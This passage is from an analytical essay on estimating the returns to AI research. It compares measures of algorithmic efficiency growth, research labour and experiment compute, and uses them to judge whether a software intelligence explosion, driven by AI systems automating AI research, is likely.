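Tadepalli uses inference efficiency to calculate how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, as the simple model of the feedback loop requires. Because the price evidence is limited, Tadepalli averages it with three rates from training. The price estimate gets half the weight, and the other three split the rest equally: Ho and colleagues' regression, the rate for computer vision, and the 9% a year that does not depend on scale. The average is 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year. Tadepalli defends combining these rates partly by arguing that the price estimate and the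 regression give similar results.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures with halving times of about six to eight months. They are the regression on training computation, the price estimate, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The agreement may be a coincidence. The regression concerns the computation needed to train a model, while the price estimate concerns the cost of running one, and there is no general reason for these to fall at the same speed.

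A simple calculation suggests that training and inference efficiency should improve at different rates. The compute needed to produce a token depends mainly on the number of parameters. When a developer divides training compute well between parameters and data, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of that compute. If a new algorithm reduces the parameters and data needed by the same factor, a fourfold gain in training efficiency halves the size of the model and thus the compute needed to run it. By this rule, the regression's 2.7-fold yearly gain in training efficiency would imply a yearly gain of only about 1.6-fold in inference efficiency.

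Ho and colleagues' results imply an even weaker link. They attribute most algorithmic progress to better use of data, which does not by itself make a model cheaper to run. Developers can use these gains to lower running costs by training a smaller model on more text, but this again substitutes training compute for inference compute.

Reasoning models widen the gap between the two measures. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to these models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. The shift therefore counts as a large gain in training efficiency, but reasoning models use far more tokens per question. The cost of running the best available models on a test has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score has fallen.

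Which measure deserves more attention depends on whether research needs more AI researchers or better ones. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both by giving training efficiency and inference efficiency separate equations. They think running more AI researchers currently adds little. In an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, further spending achieved almost nothing. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

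If AI research in general is like this, running twice as many copies of today's systems would help little, and a measure of inference efficiency would overstate the feedback loop's strength. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, and newer systems may take longer to run out of ideas. Similarly, acceleration in Tadepalli's model requires AI systems to take over new kinds of research tasks as well as become cheaper.

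### Measures that go beyond pre-training

Much recent progress has come from training done after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time reasoning models appeared, so estimates based on data that stop in 2023 do not capture it.

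Several researchers have therefore tried to measure progress in all stages of training together. One estimate by Whitfill and colleagues is about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places the results of many tests on a common scale and obtains about sixfold. Tadepalli reports that software accounts for 0.30 points of annual growth on this scale and computation for 0.27. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, software progress was equivalent to increasing computation about 5.3-fold a year, close to the sixfold estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, puts pre-training progress at several-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for an estimate of tenfold a year when all stages are included.

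The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the analysis tracks the least training computation that any model had needed so far to reach it. This amount fell about 60-fold a year, averaged over capability levels with weights that the author chose subjectively. In the LessWrong discussion of the analysis, the author reports slopes for three lower levels that correspond to between 17-fold and 26-fold a year. The analysis leaves out proprietary models without good estimates of training computation, which the author expects to make the result too low.

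However, matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can copy its methods and train on its answers, and the new model's total does not include the computation that produced those answers. The 60-fold figure is therefore useful for predicting how soon small organisations will be able to reproduce a dangerous capability, but it is a poor estimate of how fast research improves the best models.

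| Measure | Period or date | Growth per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, scale-independent part only | 2012 to 2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.09 |
| Pre-training, retrained designs | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.74 |
| Pre-training, regression | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 |
| Inference, prices at a fixed score | 2024 to 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.17 |
| All training stages, Whitfill and colleagues | Published 2025 | 3.6-fold | 1.27 |
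| All training stages, combined tests | Published 2025 | 6-fold | 1.79 |
| All training stages, Epoch AI's survey | Published 2026 | 10-fold | 2.30 |
| Catching up with earlier models | Recent models | 60-fold | 4.1 |

The growth rate of efficiency is the numerator of the growth-rate ratio, so *r* is proportional to the last column for any given measure of research input. Tadepalli's simulations use a range of only 0.42 to 2.02 log points for this rate. In these simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all their other inputs together.

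Cunningham and colleagues point out that data on training computation for models released since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, which also weakens the newest estimates.

An outsider who overestimates training computation credits too much of the improvement to larger runs and too little to algorithms. This affects the growth rate of *A* only if the percentage error changes over time. If outside estimates were accurate two years ago and are three times the true value today, using them understates algorithmic progress by 0.55 log points a year, more than half the rate that Ho and colleagues found for the decade before.

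## Counting researchers: headcount, papers, wages and quality

The growth of research input, the denominator of the growth-rate ratio, is as hard to measure as the growth of efficiency. Most studies count people in some form: employees, authors, or the number of scientists that a research budget could pay for. Every such count leaves out some research, but this biases the growth rate only if the omitted share changes over time. If the ratio of measured to true input grows at a rate *m*, the growth-rate ratio becomes

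$$\frac{g_A}{g_I + m}$$

A measure that grows too fast therefore makes *r* look too low, and a measure that grows too slowly makes it look too high.

### Headcount

OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 log points) since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli compares this with growth of about 2.4-fold a year for AI laboratories generally, a figure that Tom Davidson and colleagues took from Epoch AI's data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold a year for the leading laboratories.

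If training efficiency grows by 0.99 log points a year, the rate from the regression on published language models, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.4 if staff doubles each year and 0.9 if it triples. The regression covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff counts mostly cover later years, so these ratios only show how sensitive the result is to the staff growth rate.

All of these figures cover total staff, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that total staff may not track the number of researchers. Since 2022 OpenAI has become a large consumer business, which needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. If it hired them faster than it hired researchers, total staff grew faster than research input and the resulting *r* is too low. Davidson and colleagues also give a growth rate of 110% a year for software researchers alone, but Tadepalli points out that they inferred it from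 their model's calibration rather than measuring it.

For example, software at a hypothetical laboratory becomes eight times as efficient in three years, which is three doublings. Total staff also doubles three times, from 150 to 1,200, so the ratio of efficiency doublings to staff doublings is 1. But the number of researchers doubles only twice, from 100 to 400, so the ratio based on researchers is 1.5.

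Headcount can also grow too slowly. It leaves out contractors, and it leaves out research by AI systems, which laboratories pay for as computation.

### Papers and patents

Publications cover universities and companies all over the world, which no company's staff list does. For one of their estimates, Ho and Whitfill counted the papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. They prefer papers to people partly because a productive researcher publishes more and so counts for more. (Erdil and colleagues' estimates for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming used authors instead.)

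Paper counts miss research that companies keep to themselves. Many people who train models at AI companies never write a paper about it. If the published share of research falls by half over three years, paper counts understate the growth of research input by 0.23 log points a year. In a field whose papers grow by 0.50 log points a year, input would then grow by 0.73. If efficiency grows by 0.99, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

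Changes in how much each researcher publishes also distort the count. When researchers start splitting their results into more papers, the count rises without any extra research. If problems get harder and each paper takes more people, the count grows more slowly than research effort, and *r* comes out too high. β is supposed to measure this rising difficulty, but a paper is partly a result of research, so counting papers as input hides some of the decline in results per researcher.

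Patents have the same defect, since economists use them both as an input and as an output of research. Erdil and colleagues add that a change in patent law can make the number of filings jump or fall without any change in research. Efficiency would hardly respond to such a jump, so a regression would produce a very low and incorrect estimate of λ.

### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues calculate "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by a wage. This measure can grow at a different rate from both headcount and raw spending. Suppose average researcher pay at the invented laboratory doubles from $300,000 to $600,000 over the three years, while efficiency still rises eightfold. Its research payroll rises from $30 million a year to $240 million, and its spending on computers and other equipment rises from $30 million to $720 million.

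| Measure of input (hypothetical) | First year | Three years later | Log points per year | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 400 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Research spending | $60 million | $960 million | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Spending divided by average pay | 200 | 1,600 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

The same laboratory is above the threshold, below it or exactly on it, depending on which of the three measures is used. Raw spending is the worst of them because it counts every pay rise as extra research. Erdil and colleagues note that this problem grows with the size of a field, since a field that already employs most of the suitable people bids up their pay when it tries to expand. Dividing spending by pay removes this effect, but deflated spending still grows faster than headcount here because the laboratory spent a rising share of its budget on equipment.

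But dividing all spending by wages makes *r* too high for a laboratory that buys a lot of computation, because the price of computation falls quickly while wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule that the growth of research input is the growth of spending minus the average growth of input prices, weighted by each input's share of spending. They know of no ready-made price index for AI research. If the invented laboratory spent its whole equipment budget on computation, and the price of computation halved over the three years, its input would grow about 19-fold under this rule, compared with eightfold in the table, and the ratio would be 0.7.

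Across the whole American economy, the number of researchers has also grown more slowly than deflated research spending. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used surveys and censuses to count researchers, including only scientists and engineers who reported R&D as their work. Between 1960 and 2017 both the labour force and researchers' share of it more than doubled, so the number of researchers grew by roughly 3% a year. Bloom and colleagues' effective researchers, a measure of deflated spending, grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity grew by 1.4% a year, so the ratio of productivity growth to researcher growth is nearly 0.5 using the headcount and 0.27 using effective researchers.

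Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021) criticised the output measure in Bloom and colleagues' comparison, arguing that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation. The input series for the whole economy is also open to objection, because it is based on spending on "intellectual property products", a category in the American national accounts that includes software and the production of films, music and books as well as R&D. A boom in film production would raise measured research effort, but nobody would expect it to make factories more productive.

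A positive β is fairly safe from the objection to the input series, but the value of *r* is not. The blog Nintil tried other measures, including spending adjusted for consumer prices instead of wages, and found the same decline in research productivity each time. Bloom and colleagues also found a decline when they used simple researcher counts. But *r* depends on how fast the input grew. Graduates' wages have risen faster than consumer prices over the long run, so adjusting spending for consumer prices makes the input grow faster and *r* smaller.

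### Weighting researchers by pay

A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a research programme. To adjust for skill, economists usually weight each group of workers by its relative pay, assuming that an employer who pays one person six times as much as another expects about six times the contribution.

Suppose that 10 of the invented laboratory's first 100 researchers are senior and earn $1.2 million each, while the other 90 are juniors who earn $200,000 each. Weighted by wages, each senior researcher counts as six juniors, so the laboratory starts with 150 units of research labour. Three years later it has 16 senior researchers and 384 juniors, or 480 units. Research labour has grown 3.2-fold, while headcount has grown fourfold. Using the wage-weighted measure instead of headcount raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.8.

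This works only if the weights stay fixed. At the original rates of pay, the later and more junior workforce would earn $240,000 on average. It actually earns $600,000, so pay for each rank has risen 2.5-fold. Someone who attributed the whole increase to greater skill would measure research labour by total payroll, which rose eightfold, and would get a ratio of 1.

Rising pay is at least as likely to reflect scarcity as improved skill. When several companies compete for the few people who have trained very large models, pay can rise sharply without anyone becoming better at research. Differences in pay within a single year are better evidence of skill than changes from year to year, although within-year differences also partly reflect bargaining power and the value of keeping a well-known researcher away from a competitor.

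### Whether new researchers are weaker than earlier ones

A growing field may have to recruit people who are less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that this lowered the average ability of American researchers by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and in their model the additional graduates have lower average ability than the small group who would have gone to college anyway.

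Part of their evidence comes from people who changed jobs. Before switching, researchers who left earned about 8% less than those who stayed, and graduates who moved into research earned nearly 20% more than those who remained in other work. If the people who switch are those closest to the line between research and other work, the least committed researchers are weaker than the average researcher. They also cite a Danish study that found the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 reform expanded enrolment.

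The estimated 49% fall in researchers' average ability comes mainly from the expansion of college education, not from the job changes. Researchers became a smaller fraction of graduates over the period, which by itself slightly raised their average ability. The model estimates the size of the fall from the widening gap between high and low earners among graduates. Economists have many other explanations for rising pay inequality, and to the extent that those are right, the estimated fall is too large.

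A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Subtracting this from the 5.15% growth of Bloom and colleagues' input leaves about 4%, which raises *r* by a factor of 1.3, to roughly 0.4. Bloom and colleagues got almost the same value when they switched to wage series that allow for changes in graduates' talent. Ekerdt and Wu calculate a larger effect, a 1.85-fold increase in the long-run growth rate that standard growth models predict. In their model, which sets λ to 1, long-run growth is proportional to *r*, so *r* rises by the same factor. Even that would raise Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 to only 0.6.

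Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI laboratories. Their headcounts grow so fast that a 1.2% annual decline in average ability would be negligible, but ability could fall much faster at a laboratory that began with a few dozen exceptional people than across a whole country. If average ability halved in three years, headcount growth of 0.86 log points a year would be only 0.63 after adjusting for ability, and *r* would be 37% higher than an estimate based on headcount alone. High pay may also have drawn the best researchers out of universities, which would raise average ability at the laboratories.

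Inexperience lowers the average contribution of a company's employees, but it doesn't change how fast their total contribution grows if headcount grows at a steady rate. At 2.3-fold growth a year, at least 57% of staff joined within the past year, and that share stays the same for as long as the growth rate does.

### Whether enough novices could replace a leading researcher

Weighting researchers by pay still assumes that some number of juniors can do the work of one senior researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour were a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

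A low λ does not resolve the objection, because the formula still gives a finite number of students for any task. For example, if λ is 0.4, raising the pace of progress tenfold takes 316 times as many researchers of the same kind.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that must all be done. People who can do only some of them add less and less as their numbers grow, because the remaining tasks limit progress. At the invented laboratory, the number of juniors grew 4.3-fold and the number of senior researchers 1.6-fold. If only senior researchers' time limited progress, research input grew 1.6-fold and the ratio is 4.4, compared with 1.5 when everyone in the same personnel records counts equally.

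A single labour index is still adequate for a period in which the mix of researchers hardly changed. If every group grows at the same rate, total research labour grows at that rate too, however easily one group can replace another. The resulting *r* is less reliable when applied to a future in which only one kind of researcher grows in number, as would happen if AI systems could do only the junior work.

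Tadepalli's calculation still has part of the problem. The model separates tasks that AI can do from tasks that only humans can do, but it treats all human researchers as identical and measures their growth by total staff. It also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. Tadepalli acknowledges this assumption of interchangeability and argues that it is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

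### Where to draw the boundary

Even a perfect measure of research labour needs a rule for whose labour to include. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study artificial light, whose price has fallen enormously, but gave up because they could not construct a matching research series. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and each came from a different line of research.

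Language models pose the same difficulty. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer depends on residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and owe much to computer vision research. A count of papers on language leaves out that research. A count of OpenAI's employees also leaves out the university research they read and build on.

Including outsiders usually lowers the growth rate of input, as it probably would have for computer vision. Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 in three years, the number of relevant researchers elsewhere grows from 9,000 to 10,000, and efficiency again rises eightfold. The laboratory's own staff doubles 3.3 times, which gives a ratio of 0.9, while the total doubles once, from 10,000 to 20,000, which gives a ratio of 3.

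The ratio depends heavily on how relevant the outsiders' work is. If only one in ten of them works on anything that helps, the total grows from 1,900 to 11,000 and the ratio is 1.2. Ho and Whitfill mention that methods from universities may not work at the scale of the largest training runs, which is a reason to give outsiders a low weight.

Published growth rates for AI differ almost as much as those in the example. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.207 log points. Dividing 0.99 by 0.207 gives a ratio of 4.8, compared with 1.2 for OpenAI's staff alone. Tadepalli mentions the sector figure only briefly, without saying which employers it covers, and bases the main estimate on laboratory staff.

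Counting research from a neighbouring field as input can also lower the estimate of *r*, if that field is growing faster. The number of tests on Stockfish grew by 0.23 log points a year, but the engine's largest improvement came from neural networks. The number of authors working on deep learning for computer vision alone grew by 0.64 log points a year. Including even part of neural network research in the input for chess would probably make that input grow faster and lower the estimate of *r* below 0.825.

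Borrowed ideas also change what *r* means. Suppose progress depends equally on research inside and outside the laboratory, so that research input is the square root of their product. In the example with 1,000 and 9,000 researchers, input then grows 3.3-fold and *r* is 1.7, but this is the return to doubling both kinds of research. If the laboratory doubles its own staff and outside research stays the same, efficiency doubles only 0.86 times. The higher number applies to a software intelligence explosion only if AI systems would also take over the research that universities and other companies now do.

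### What companies publish

Outside researchers have to use total headcount because AI companies publish little about who does what. A partial exception is a catalogue that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic described in 2026. According to Tadepalli, it sorts the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only overall shares, not the task list or individual ratings.

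Staff time measures research input better than headcount does, since it excludes salespeople and counts a half-time researcher as half. But a single catalogue cannot provide a growth rate, and neither can a series of percentages, because percentages add up to 100 whatever the total. To estimate *r*, outsiders would need the total hours of research in at least two years. With hours for each type of task, they could also check whether the work that only senior people do is growing as fast as the rest.

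Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for simpler figures: staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, and total annual research spending, with a price index that each company constructs itself. The staff numbers would be enough to correct for growth in sales and support staff, and with average pay for each group, outsiders could also weight researchers by skill. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same computers. The answers would be guesses, but from people who decide every year whether to hire.

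## Counting compute as a research input

AI research is largely experimental, so if a laboratory doubled its research staff without buying more computers, many of the new people would have to wait for a free machine. The leading companies also spend more on compute for research than on researchers. A staff count therefore leaves out the larger and faster-growing input. Including compute lowers one estimate of *r* for language models from about 1.3 to just below 1.

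### What experiment compute does

To test a new training method, a researcher typically trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their losses. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the benefit persists. The lab then combines the successful changes in bigger trial runs to catch flaws before its most expensive run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) also count the compute that companies use to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release.

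Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which brings research compute in 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

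The cost of the final runs is a rougher estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. But even if all the final runs together had cost $1 billion, 80% of the computation budget would have gone to something else.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Denain and Wu caution that these percentages measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Chips often stand idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

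### Combining labour and compute

To estimate *r*, we need a single growth rate for research input. Let *L* be research labour, *K* experiment compute, and *I* = *F*(*L*, *K*) the input they produce together. Differentiating the logarithm of *I* with respect to time gives

$$g_I = \varepsilon_L\,g_L + \varepsilon_K\,g_K$$

where ε<sub>L</sub> and ε<sub>K</sub> are the elasticities of research input to labour and compute. Nobody observes these elasticities, but we can infer them from a laboratory's budget if it gets its research at the lowest possible cost. In that case the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research input as the last dollar spent on labour. Otherwise the laboratory could get more for the same money by moving some from one to the other. With prices *p*<sub>K</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub>,

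$$\frac{\partial F/\partial K}{p_K} = \frac{\partial F/\partial L}{p_L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_K}{\varepsilon_L} = \frac{p_K K}{p_L L}$$

The second equation follows because an elasticity is the marginal product multiplied by the quantity of the input and divided by *I*. The ratio of the elasticities therefore equals the ratio of spending. If we scale *I* so that doubling both inputs doubles it, the elasticities add up to 1, and ε<sub>K</sub> is simply the compute share *s*. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this scaling loses nothing, because λ absorbs any other returns to scale. The result is a spending-weighted average:

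$$g_I = (1-s)\,g_L + s\,g_K$$

The formula makes intuitive sense. When a laboratory spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff. A laboratory that spends its money well must therefore expect the extra compute to bring twice the benefit.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the compute share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion give a share of 59%. The share is about 75% if they count only research staff but add those employees' equity and a broader set of research costs. They use the midpoint, 67%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is consistent with the 67% figure.

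The lower figure, however, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's breakdown. If final runs cost only $500 million, most of the training budget also paid for experiments. Experiment compute would then be $4.5 billion against $700 million of salaries, or 87% of the two combined. That share is probably too high because the salaries leave out equity, although they also include people who do no research.

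Cost minimisation is a strong assumption for an industry growing this quickly. A company may want more researchers at the going wage but be unable to find or train them fast enough. It may also buy chips early in case they become scarce. In both cases, an extra researcher is worth more than its budget share implies, and the elasticity to compute is below the compute share. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect the company's beliefs about the value of each input, even when it chooses the inputs imperfectly.

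### One set of growth rates and three results

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after November 2022 show how much the treatment of compute matters. They estimate that efficiency grew by 1.1 log points per year, staff by 0.85 and compute by 1.3.

| Calculation | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff is the only input | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute are both inputs | 1.1 / (0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3) | 0.96 |
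| AI labour grows while compute stays fixed | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

The first two results are competing estimates of *r*. Both are growth-rate ratios, and they differ only in what they count as input.

The value of 0.32 is not a third estimate of *r*. It shows what the second estimate implies for a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. To derive it, suppose the elasticities stay constant, so that *I* = *K*<sup>s</sup>*L*<sup>1−s</sup>, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. If *K* is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to *A*, the Jones equation becomes

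$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{(1-s)\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress now accelerates only if (1 − *s*)*r* is above 1. With a compute share *s* of two thirds, doubling labour alone raises research input by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or 26%. Doubling both a laboratory's staff and its compute would eventually raise efficiency 1.9-fold, compared with 1.25-fold for doubling staff alone.

Comparing the staff-only estimate of 1.29 with the threshold of 1 assumes that compute contributed nothing to past research, but models of a software intelligence explosion usually include compute as an input. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute constant while cognitive labour rises in proportion to the level of software.

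If λ is 0.6 and the fixed-compute value is 0.32, each doubling of efficiency takes about a third longer than the one before. The fixed-compute value depends heavily on the compute share, although *r* does not.

| Compute share | *r* with both inputs | Value with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

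The *r* column barely changes with the weights because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. Holding compute fixed multiplies the whole result by the labour share. At these growth rates, the last column would exceed 1 only if the compute share were below 16%. With a compute share of two thirds, efficiency would have to have grown by more than 3.45 log points a year, or about 31-fold, for the last column to exceed 1.

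The compute growth rate of 1.3 log points a year is based on OpenAI's spending, so it understates growth in compute if a dollar buys more computation each year. If hardware prices fell 1.3-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues used for inference, compute grew by 1.56 log points a year. That lowers *r* to 0.83 and the fixed-compute value to 0.28. More recent spending growth is slightly slower. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, or an increase of 1.1 log points. This total includes compute for serving customers, so research compute may have grown at a different rate.

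### Can researchers replace compute?

The factor of one third depends on the Cobb–Douglas function, in which compute becomes neither more nor less of a bottleneck as labour grows. A more general function allows for both possibilities:

$$F = \left[a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The constant *a* is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

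Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case implies for AI research on fixed hardware.

| Labour and compute | σ | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Cobb–Douglas | exactly 1 | *r* above 1/(1 − *s*), which is 3 at a compute share of two thirds |
| Complements | below 1 | β below 0 |

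If labour and compute are substitutes, labour can eventually replace compute, and the original threshold applies. If they are complements, research input has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, and the historical evidence suggests it is not.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a commercial database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They then regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of the wage to the price of compute. If the companies minimise costs, the slope of this regression is σ.

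The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, the laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That share would have fallen if they had needed the two in fairly fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu also considered a different definition of the input, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just computation in general. The number of such experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the laboratory's main models. When Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression to account for this, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with 0, which would mean that additional researchers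 achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

The same history can support both results. Suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold while wages stay the same, research compute per employee rises 100-fold, and training runs grow 1,000-fold. If the research input is measured in computation, a tenfold change in relative prices produced a 100-fold change in quantities, so σ is 2. But if it is measured in experiments of a fixed size relative to the largest model, each experiment now costs 100 times as much and the number per employee has fallen tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

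The second estimate has the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the relative number of large experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. It also puts nearly the same figures on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence that the model is right.

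On the other hand, they point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. Both versions also assume that companies minimise costs, and four companies are too few to average out errors in guessed wages and chip types. The study provides better evidence that the definition of an experiment matters than it does for any particular value of σ.

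Research in the wider economy appears to use complementary inputs. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 to 0.8 between research workers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers, in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year and the number of research workers by 2.1%. They conclude that researchers lacked the equipment to find ideas, and that ideas did not get harder to find.

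Their conclusion partly reflects how they measure output. They count new patent applications, while the Jones equation concerns proportional growth. When they divide applications by the number of patents already in force, they find that this ratio grew more slowly than research employment. Their estimate of σ is more useful here, although a telescope or a chemistry laboratory may limit researchers differently from a cluster of chips.

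### Cheaper and smaller experiments

If labour and compute are complements, AI research has a maximum speed with the present stock of chips. With both inputs set to 1 today, *F* approaches *a*<sup>1/ρ</sup> as *L* grows without limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling with equal weights on labour and compute. The last column of the table instead uses a weight of two thirds on compute, to match Ho and Whitfill's compute share.

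| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Forethought considers a speed ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. With a weight of two thirds on compute, a ceiling of 30 would require ρ to be about −0.12, so the same reasoning implies even weaker complementarity. But the argument depends on a judgement about the ceiling, and a sceptic could accept a low one.

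Forethought also questions whether estimates from other industries apply at all. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while automated AI research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also concern the number of workers, not their ability. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's best.

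A more direct reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so fixed hardware no longer caps the number of experiments.

This reply does not rescue the fixed-compute value of 0.32, however. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper in the future, they did so in the past too. Effective experiment compute then grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 log points a year, total input by 1.88, and *r* is only 0.58. There is no longer a factor of one third, because labour and experiments both grow with *A*, but 0.58 is still below the threshold. In the Cobb–Douglas case the two methods always agree on whether progress accelerates, because their conditions are equivalent:

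$$g_A > s(g_A+g_K)+(1-s)g_L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-s)g_A > s\,g_K+(1-s)g_L$$

When we measure past input in raw compute, the estimated β already includes the benefit of experiments that need less compute. Combining the *r* of 0.96 with future experiments that need less compute would count that benefit twice. The reply therefore matters mainly if labour and compute are complements, in which case it removes the upper limit.

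It also fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm makes a laboratory's experiments and its main training run more productive by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from runs a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of useful experiments by 1,000. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their estimate of σ or the conditions for acceleration, but a multiplier that keeps rising as AI systems get better at extrapolating would relieve the bottleneck.

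Forethought argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If progress strictly depended on such experiments, it should have slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ near 0, but weaker evidence against mild complementarity, because the number of researchers rose at the same time and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

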